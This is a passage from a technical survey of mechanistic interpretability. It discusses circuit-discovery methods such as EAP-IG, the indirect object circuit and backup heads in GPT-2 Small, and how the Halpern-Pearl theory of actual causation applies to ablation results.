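According to Méloux and colleagues, computing exact scores takes two runs of the model per edge and per prompt. For GPT-2 Small, 500 prompts would take about 32 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates all the scores at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

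g(e) ≈ (z_u* − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M(x)

where z_u and z_u* are the outputs of u on the original and counterfactual prompts, M is the metric, and ∇_v M(x) is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The gradient gives the change in the metric per unit of change in the input. Multiplying it by the actual change in u's output gives a straight-line estimate of the effect.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the metric levels off. Suppose, as an invented example, that the metric equals an activation up to a cap of 1, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so its true effect is −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

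EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024) adds integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0), only the first is below the cap, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. More points would bring the score closer to −1.

Researchers then average the scores and use them to choose the circuit's edges. They can keep a set number of the highest-scoring edges, keep all edges above a threshold, or start at the output and add strong edges only if they lead into a component already in the circuit. An automatically found circuit therefore depends on the chosen size or threshold as well as on the prompts and counterfactuals.

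The circuit a method finds also depends on how the method treats token positions. The 2022 circuit assigns each head to particular tokens, but automatic methods usually add up an edge's scores over the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause. A positive score at one token can cancel a negative score at another, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank an edge with a large effect at one.

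They measured both errors on this task in GPT-2 Small. Preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while switching to a different subset of the data changed 3.9%. The second error affected 17.5% of the top edges, compared with 3.6% for the switch in data. Their method scores each position separately and lets a whole phrase count as one position, so that prompts of different lengths can be combined. On another task, completing a date range with a later year, the method produced circuits with similar faithfulness and orders of magnitude fewer edges.

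Wu and Barez use EAP-IG because it was the most effective method on MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. MIB scores a method by how closely its circuits reproduce the full model's output over a range of circuit sizes. The score does not measure whether the method would pick the same edges on another sample.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, used EAP-IG to find a circuit on each, and measured the overlap between circuits (the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number found in either). Averaged over three models and three tasks, including indirect object identification, the overlap was 0.56. It was 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

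Part of the variation comes from the model, since even exact edge effects differ from prompt to prompt. EAP adds more variation, and the standard deviation of an edge's estimated effect often exceeded its mean.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. For this task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and replacement values. One of the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.07 with the median circuit. But these circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of the prompts. They were poor explanations to begin with, and changing one or two edges in such small circuits can change the overlap a lot. The result is a reason to distrust very sparse circuits found automatically, and a weaker reason to distrust the 26 heads. Méloux and colleagues note that the circuits could share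 a stable core of important edges while the edges around it vary.

Averaging over a dataset does have one advantage, which Wu and Barez found when they limited EAP-IG to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. The circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance, while circuits from single prompts recovered, on average, less than 50% of its performance on those prompts. They attribute this to noise in the gradients, which averaging reduces. Practitioners have not settled on one algorithm, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, includes thirteen.

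### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. They added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly and the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

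This successful prediction counts in favour of the circuit, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the weakness without it. The result is a problem for the three-step algorithm, however. If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both, leaving nothing to output, but the model still chose Mary in more than three quarters of cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 prompts in each of three forms: the original, a form in which "Mary" occurs twice, and a form in which it occurs three times. First they ran the 2022 circuit on them, and then they searched for a new circuit for each of the two new forms:

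| Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | 2022 circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the 2022 circuit outperformed the full model, scoring 1.29 with two occurrences and 2.59 with three. These high scores are an artefact of the ablation rather than evidence that the circuit generalises well. In the 2022 circuit, the relevant paths into the Duplicate Token heads start only at the second "John". The test therefore replaces the paths from the second "Mary" with averages, which deletes the information that Mary was also repeated. The rest of the circuit then suppresses John as usual. With three occurrences, the circuit's logit difference is about the same as with one, because the ablation has removed most of what distinguishes the prompts.

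Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second occurrence of the subject, and say that the full model doesn't solve the prompts this way. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to "John". This would explain a correct but weaker preference for "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2 tends to attend to whichever name comes first.

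The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the 2022 circuit, which has 110 edges. The circuit for two occurrences adds ten edges, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, and the circuit for three occurrences adds ten more. The added edges make the circuit's answer worse, which brings it closer to the full model's answer. The new circuits recover 77% and 79% of the full model's logit difference.

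Nainani and colleagues favour the reading that the circuit is more general than its discoverers knew, and they have decent evidence. When they repeated the search over all the model's heads on the new prompts, the same Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects. The added edges also do for "Mary" what the old ones do for "John". But this reading depends on thinking of the circuit as a list of heads. Wang and colleagues drew it as a list of connections at particular tokens, and in that form it failed on the new prompts and needed additions for each one.

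The other reading is that the description was wrong. Whether it was depends on which prompts it was meant to cover. Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements the three steps on their templates, where only one name occurs twice. On those prompts, "remove every repeated name", "remove the name that was repeated most recently" and "reduce attention to repeated names by varying amounts" all give the same answer, so testing on the templates could not distinguish them. Testing on prompts with two repeated names can, and it rules out complete removal of every repeated name as an algorithm for all prompts of this kind.

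The evidence better fits a graded description, in which each repetition weakens a name and the Name Movers favour whichever name remains stronger. This matches the falling logit differences of 3.48, 2.12 and 1.23. It still doesn't explain why heads 7.3 and 7.9 prefer "John" when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had said they did not understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition heads.

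So the heads have generalized better than the algorithm, at least to prompts that differ from the originals by an added sentence or two. Results for larger changes are less encouraging. In 2026, Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the task that changed the number of people, the grammar (active or passive) or the names (single letters instead of real ones). They tested each circuit on another variant and compared it with the circuit found there. In GPT-2 Small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the other pair. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 3 of 21 pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for 4.

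A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two overlap. Some of the failures may also come from the discovery method. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts they used to find the circuits. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, resampling the prompts used for discovery changed many edges.

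## Backup attention heads and the cause of a single answer

In the indirect object circuit, three heads called Name Movers copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating path patching on the damaged model revealed other heads that now had a strong direct effect on the logits. The eight strongest are the circuit's Backup Name Movers. These heads are also active in the undamaged model, where four closely resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

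Two reasonable tests of importance therefore give different results. The Name Movers rank first under path patching, which freezes the other heads, but look almost dispensable under plain ablation, which lets later heads respond. Both measurements are correct, so anyone who asks what caused the answer "Mary" has to decide which one is relevant.

### Repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

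They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the drop in that logit when they resample-ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. The total effect ought to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. At middle layers, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

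Part of this response came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer and push less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. But almost all of the response there came from the MLPs, so that figure is mostly evidence that the MLPs pushed the answer down less, and it is little evidence about substitute heads.

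Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

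Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm and involves no other component. LayerNorm divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head whose output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling is 2% (invented numbers). The logit becomes 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which gives a self-repair of 0.19. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to LayerNorm.

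Opposition between components is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, on nearly all tokens. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like repair. GPT-2 does not show this pattern between adjacent layers, so the pattern can't explain the Backup Name Movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a more direct challenge, arguing that the opposition researchers observe after deleting a component is a coupling that already exists in the intact model. On the indirect object task, it found seven heads whose response followed its proposed relation to the size of the intervention,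 and all seven were counterweights.

Both mechanisms can operate in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens became almost inactive. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads respond to more than the loss of that direct input.

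Finding a backup head requires removing the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of GPT-2 Small's heads by two methods and measured how highly each method ranked the eight known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the Name Movers were removed gave 0.94.

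### The but-for test and its repair

Lawyers often test whether A caused B by asking whether B would have happened without A. Ablation applies this test to a component of a network, but the test fails when a backup takes over for the removed component and the answer stays the same.

Philosophers call this preemption. Either of two causes could have produced the outcome, but one acts and prevents the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application fails because she is a woman. Her credit is also bad, but nobody checks it. Had she been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and still refused her. By the but-for test, her gender therefore played no part in the decision, which is plainly wrong. In overdetermination, by contrast, both causes act, as when two fatal shots are fired at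 once.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to handle such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it, and his 2016 book *Actual Causality* develops the modified version. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine their values. A set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

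1. X really had the values x, and the outcome really happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every single-variable but-for cause is an actual cause. In Alice's case, W is the result of the credit check. In the actual situation, no check failed. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause of the refusal.

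Earlier versions of the definition allowed W to take values that it never had. The modified version only allows W to be frozen at its actual value. It still allows any alternative value x′, which for a network component could be zero, an average or the component's value on another prompt. This choice can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the results of zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely for the same neurons.

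### A main head and its backup

Consider a model with a main head N, a backup head B and an output O. N fires whenever the prompt calls for a certain name. B fires when the prompt calls for the name and N is silent. O is 1 (the model gives the name) if either head fires. On a prompt that calls for the name:

| Experiment | N | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove N | 0 | 1 | 1 |
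| Remove N and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing head N alone leaves the output O unchanged, so N fails the but-for test. But the backup head B was inactive in the ordinary run, and if B is kept inactive, removing N changes O. N is therefore an actual cause of the answer. B is not, because it was inactive and O doesn't depend on it even when other components are held at their values from the ordinary run.

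Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts call for the name. Removing N changes nothing on those 600, because B fires instead, or on the other 400, where N doesn't fire. The average effect of removing N across all 1,000 prompts is therefore zero, although N caused the answer on all 600 that call for the name. If the experimenter also holds B at its actual value, removing N changes O by −0.6 on average.

The average effect of removing a head can also be zero because its effects on different prompts cancel, for example if removal lowers a logit by 0.4 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.4 on the other half. The token-by-token variation that Rushing and Nanda found makes partial cancellation likely. Results for individual prompts would reveal the cancellation, whereas in the model with N and B every individual result is also zero.

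The direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured is a graded version of the experiment in the third row, since measuring it means freezing every other component at its actual value. The attribution graphs discussed later similarly hold attention patterns fixed. The definition doesn't require freezing everything, so an experimenter can freeze the backups and leave the Name Movers free. The S-Inhibition heads influence the answer through the Name Movers, so freezing the Name Movers would hide that influence.

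Whether a head is a cause also depends on which outcome is being explained. A head that adds 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.5 may be a cause of the difference being that large without being a cause of the answer. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. No single vote is a cause of the victory, but any eight of the winning votes together are, because switching eight reverses the result and switching seven does not. Similarly, many heads that each add a little to the logit of the same name can together be a cause of the answer even when no single head is.

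### Backups and counterweights

The definition is less helpful if the later head is a counterweight, which opposes N whenever N is active. Suppose N adds 2.0 to the logit difference in both of these invented networks:

| Later head | Ordinary run | Remove N | Remove N and freeze the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 1.0 + 0 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 1.0 + 0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Counterweight | 3.0 + 2.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 | 3.0 + 0 + 0 = 3.0 | 3.0 + 0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |

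The first number in each sum is the contribution of the rest of the network. The three experiments give the same results in both networks, so in both the modified definition counts N as a cause of the difference exceeding 2.0. This is hard to accept in the second network, because N and the counterweight cancel out and the rest of the network supplies the whole answer.

Halpern discusses a story with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the drinker survives only because of the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under every version of the definition. Most people would disagree, since the antidote only cancels a danger that it brought about.

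Halpern's remedy is to ask how normal the imagined situation is compared with the real one. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that the equations alone do not determine what caused what. But normality doesn't clearly separate the two networks, because it is abnormal both for a counterweight to have nothing to oppose and for a backup to stay inactive after N is removed. The later head's own contribution in the ordinary run is a better guide, since it is about zero for a backup and negative for a counterweight. Resolving the dispute over GPT-2's backup heads therefore depends partly on measurements of the intact model, which ablation alone does not provide.

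### Single events and general claims

"N caused this answer" is a singular causal claim about one occasion, while "removing N makes no difference on average" is a general causal claim about a kind of event across a population. Halpern illustrates the distinction with "David's smoking gave him cancer" and "smoking causes lung cancer".

On an old view associated with David Hume, a claim that one event caused another is true because the two events are an instance of a regularity. Elizabeth Anscombe rejected this in her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*. She held that an effect derives from its cause, as when one thing pushes or burns another, and that this can be true of a single case even if no general law covers it.

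James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains both kinds of claim in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y in the general sense if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. To identify an actual cause, Woodward looks at one route from X to Y and holds other influences on Y at their actual values, which is close to Halpern's procedure. Christopher Hitchcock's *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001) distinguishes the effect along one route from the net effect along all of them. Contraceptive pills can promote thrombosis directly, but they also help prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. Their net effect could therefore be zero even though they cause thrombosis in some women. Similarly, N has a positive effect on O along its own route and an offsetting effect through B.

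A network's weights are exact laws that govern every run, so there is always some generality behind a single answer. That generality need not include a regularity at the level of heads. With the same weights, head N may produce the name on one prompt and a different head may produce it on another.

### Missed causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have taken counterfactual theories of causation for granted and inherited two of those theories' problems.

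The first problem is that a search can miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one barely lowers the third, so a search that tests one neuron at a time may discard both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with an input X, two nodes A and B that copy it, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. When any node outside the circuit is set to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete one. Setting B to 1 when X is 0 shows that {A} is incomplete, because the full model then outputs 1 while {A}, which does not include B, still outputs 0.

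Mueller recommends both ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same combination to discover circuits, and attributes differences between the circuits found in different runs to undetected "or" structures.

The modified definition treats this case differently from preemption, counting A and B together as a cause of the output but neither by itself. This result depends on which variables the causal model includes. In Halpern's parallel example, lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire. When he adds variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning, the match or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause separately. Researchers who use heads as the nodes of a network's graph may therefore reach a different conclusion from those who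 use neurons.

Mueller treats backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablation would find the main head but miss the backup. This is right when the backup only partly compensates for the ablated head. When it compensates fully, as in the model with N and B, ablating N also shows no effect, so simple ablation misses both heads.

The second problem Mueller raises is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a chain of edges in a circuit does not show that the output depends on the first component. Mueller therefore suggests reading each edge as a claim about only the two components it connects. One case where dependence is transitive is a bottleneck, in which every path from the first component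 to the output passes through the middle one, and the first can bring about every value of the middle one.

Requiring every component to affect the output can also leave part of a mechanism unexplained. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, contained a feature for the next number in a sequence but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the target instead of the output, he found detectors for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, which together explained how the feature arose.

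The replies have mostly accepted the problems but disputed how serious they are. *Skill Path* (2024), which traces language skills through circuits, restates both problems as pitfalls of existing interventions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats overdetermination as a practical difficulty that every interventionist science faces, and concludes that mechanistic interpretability faces no difficulties in principle. Mueller's own position is similar. He thinks counterfactual methods are still the most workable, and he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with the same effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference.

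### From one run to many, and back

If N is an actual cause on one prompt, then N can cause the answer, and the claim that N never matters for the task is false. Some intervention involving N must also change the output, though this is the weakest kind of general claim. A result on one prompt doesn't show how often N is a cause or what effect removing it has on average.

A random sample of prompts supports a broader claim than a single prompt does. If N is an actual cause on all 300 prompts drawn independently from a task distribution, we can be 95% confident that it is an actual cause on more than 99% of that distribution. This estimate does not apply to prompts from other distributions.

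Neurons that are sufficient for an output on nearby prompts may not have caused it. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a few neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that keep its output the same when the prompt is altered. In a sentiment task, an average of 1.5 neurons preserved the output on 92% of the altered prompts. But the method sets each neuron to 6.5 times the largest activation recorded across those prompts. The first condition of the modified definition requires a cause to have actually occurred, so these settings show how to force the output but may not show what produced it.

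A true claim about every prompt in a set applies to each member, but an average effect supports a much weaker conclusion about single prompts. If removing a component N changes the metric on average, it must change the metric on at least one prompt. N is then a but-for cause of the metric's value on that prompt, though the average doesn't identify which prompt it is. An average effect of zero doesn't rule out N as the cause of a particular answer.

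Suppose N is a cause of the answer on 90% of the prompts in a distribution. If we know nothing else about a new prompt from that distribution, it is sensible to be 90% confident that N is a cause of its answer. If we know that the prompt mentions "Mary" twice, we should instead use the percentage among prompts that mention "Mary" twice, which may be quite different. To find out what caused the answer to this particular prompt, we still have to trace the model's computation on it.

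## One task traced prompt by prompt

Suppose a network solves 60 of 100 prompts using only component A and the other 40 using only component B. Removing the component in use lowers the score on that prompt from 1 to 0, and removing the other changes nothing. The average effect over the dataset is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so a standard search returns the circuit {A, B}. That circuit matches the network on all 100 prompts, but it doesn't describe any single run, because each run depends on only one component.

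Call this the switching network, and compare it with a blending network, in which A supplies 0.6 of the score and B supplies 0.4 on every prompt:

| | Switching network | Blending network |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average effect of B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score of {A, B} | 1 on every prompt | 1 on every prompt |
| Score of {A} | 1 on 60 prompts, 0 on 40 | 0.6 on every prompt |

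The networks have the same dataset averages, including the average score of {A}, and differ only in their results on single prompts. A search that relies on averages can also miss a component that matters for only a few prompts. If a component C solved 5 of the 100 prompts, its average effect would be 0.05, and a search might drop it. The remaining circuit would score 0.95 on average, well above the usual 80% target, but fail on all five prompts.

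### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately created a situation like the switching network's. They combined 300 prompts from each of two tasks that a model handles differently into one dataset, then searched for a single circuit with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that scores all edges at once. They kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. They drew the task pairs from indirect object identification, adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects in labelled boxes and names the object in one of them.

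These are the scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's prompts, while the circuit found on a mixture of the tasks does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for completing sequences scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, and a circuit from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

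Most of the mixed circuit's edges come from the two single-task circuits. In the Llama example, 28% of them appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since the mixed circuit is the same size as the addition circuit, it kept just 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matched that circuit's score of 0.92. More than half of the addition circuit could be dropped, which left room for a second mechanism.

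The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 Small, when indirect object prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on those prompts alone. At 40%, it matched that circuit's score.

The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with the cruder EAP. In one of the two exceptions, the single-task circuits already worked fairly well on each other's task, so there was little to mix. In the other, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. Patching edges directly, without gradients, gave the same pattern as EAP-IG on the one pair where it was feasible. They conclude that a search can merge mechanisms without the faithfulness score revealing it, but they don't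 claim that this always happens.

### Variants of the same task

Researchers rarely mix two tasks by accident, but they may well mix two ways of solving one task. To look for this, Rai and colleagues ran the transfer test described earlier for indirect objects on all four tasks, with 32 variants in total and 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit. The shortfall when a circuit from variant i meets prompts from variant j is

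Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is the faithfulness score, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the set of test prompts from variant j. Both terms use the same prompts, so a variant that is hard for every circuit doesn't produce a shortfall.

A small shortfall could be chance, so each variant has a noise floor that estimates how large chance differences get. It is calculated by scoring the same circuit on two random resamples of the variant's 200 test prompts, repeating this 2,000 times, and taking the difference that 95% of the comparisons stay under. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the floor reached 21.9 for one entity-binding variant. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

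| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring boxes shared more edges than circuits for distant ones. In sequence completion, however, circuits transferred in both directions every time, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit.

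Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs in the last column as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Two-way transfer doesn't prove a single mechanism either. If the switching network used A on 60% of the prompts in one variant and 50% in another, both searches would return {A, B}, and the circuits would transfer perfectly. The share of edges that two circuits have in common doesn't settle whether their mechanisms are the same, since the median share was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

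### Sorting the prompts before the search

Since the trouble comes from averaging over unlike prompts, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, so that the prompt becomes a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list, which has between ten thousand and a million entries, to 20 numbers.
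4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

In the switching network, 60 prompts would get a one for A and a zero for B, and 40 would get the reverse, so the procedure would find two groups. In the blending network, every prompt would get a one for both, so the procedure would find one group.

When a dataset mixed whole tasks, every group contained prompts from a single task. For GPT-2 Small, a dataset of indirect object and sequence prompts split into seven such groups. Each group's circuit scored well on its own task and close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the earlier mixtures.

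Within a task the results are weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, all of the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a group dominated by their own variant, where random assignment would give 50%. But the circuits from these groups divided cleanly by variant for only four of the seven pairs, and random groups produced a division for two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

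In these tests, the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many within tasks, so Rai and colleagues instead used the number of variants they had written, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know. Any errors in the EAP-IG scores also carry over to the groups, so Rai and colleagues call the groups hypotheses about mechanisms. There is no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, so a set of circuits can't yet be used to predict which of them the model will use on that prompt.

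### A circuit from one forward pass

Franco and colleagues avoid averaging altogether. Their method, ACC++ (from "attention-causal communication"), explains why each attention head attends where it does on one prompt. It starts from the head's attention score, x_dᵀ Ω x_s, for a destination token d and a source token s. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, turns Ω into a sum of simple terms:

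x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Each term pairs a direction u_k at the destination token with a direction v_k at the source token, with strength σ_k. The head attends strongly when the two tokens' vectors match along one or more of these pairs. GPT-2 Small has 64 pairs per head.

The vector x_d is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components. ACC++ splits each of those outputs along each direction u_k, and every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. The rest of the procedure is a search for the candidates that matter:

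1. Estimate each candidate's contribution to the attention weight on s, using integrated gradients.
2. Remove the candidate with the largest contribution, recompute the weight, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold.
3. Do the same at the source tokens, with the directions v_k.
4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that wrote the removed signals.

The explanation starts with the heads that directly affect the answer's logit. The threshold for attention weight is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly.

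Suppose a head can attend to four tokens, so the threshold is 0.625. The source token has a score of 5 and the other three have 2 each, which gives the source an attention weight of 0.87. Three candidate signals add 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to the source token's score alone, and a fourth adds 2.0 to every token's score. The fourth adds the most to the source token's score but doesn't change its weight, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Removing the 1.2 signal lowers the weight to 0.67, and also removing the 1.0 signal lowers it to 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the search stops. The circuit contains these two signals and leaves out the 0.8 signal, although that signal also raised the weight.

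ACC++ circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average, compared with 205 and 639 for its predecessor. Most signals use a single direction. Removing the selected signals barely altered the vectors in the residual stream, but it changed the model's performance on the task much more than removing random signals did. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a rule of thumb and that the tracing stops at MLPs, so ACC++ doesn't identify what caused an MLP to write a signal.

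### Two name orders, one attention head

Franco and colleagues traced prompts from 15 templates in two name orders and kept the ones the model answered correctly. In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to"), and in the BABA order, the subject comes first ("When John and Mary…"). They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of signals the circuits did not have in common, then grouped nearby circuits.

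GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear division by template within either. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed more and smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates. So the circuits for what people describe as one task vary in different ways in the two models, and a dataset balanced for one model may be badly balanced for another.

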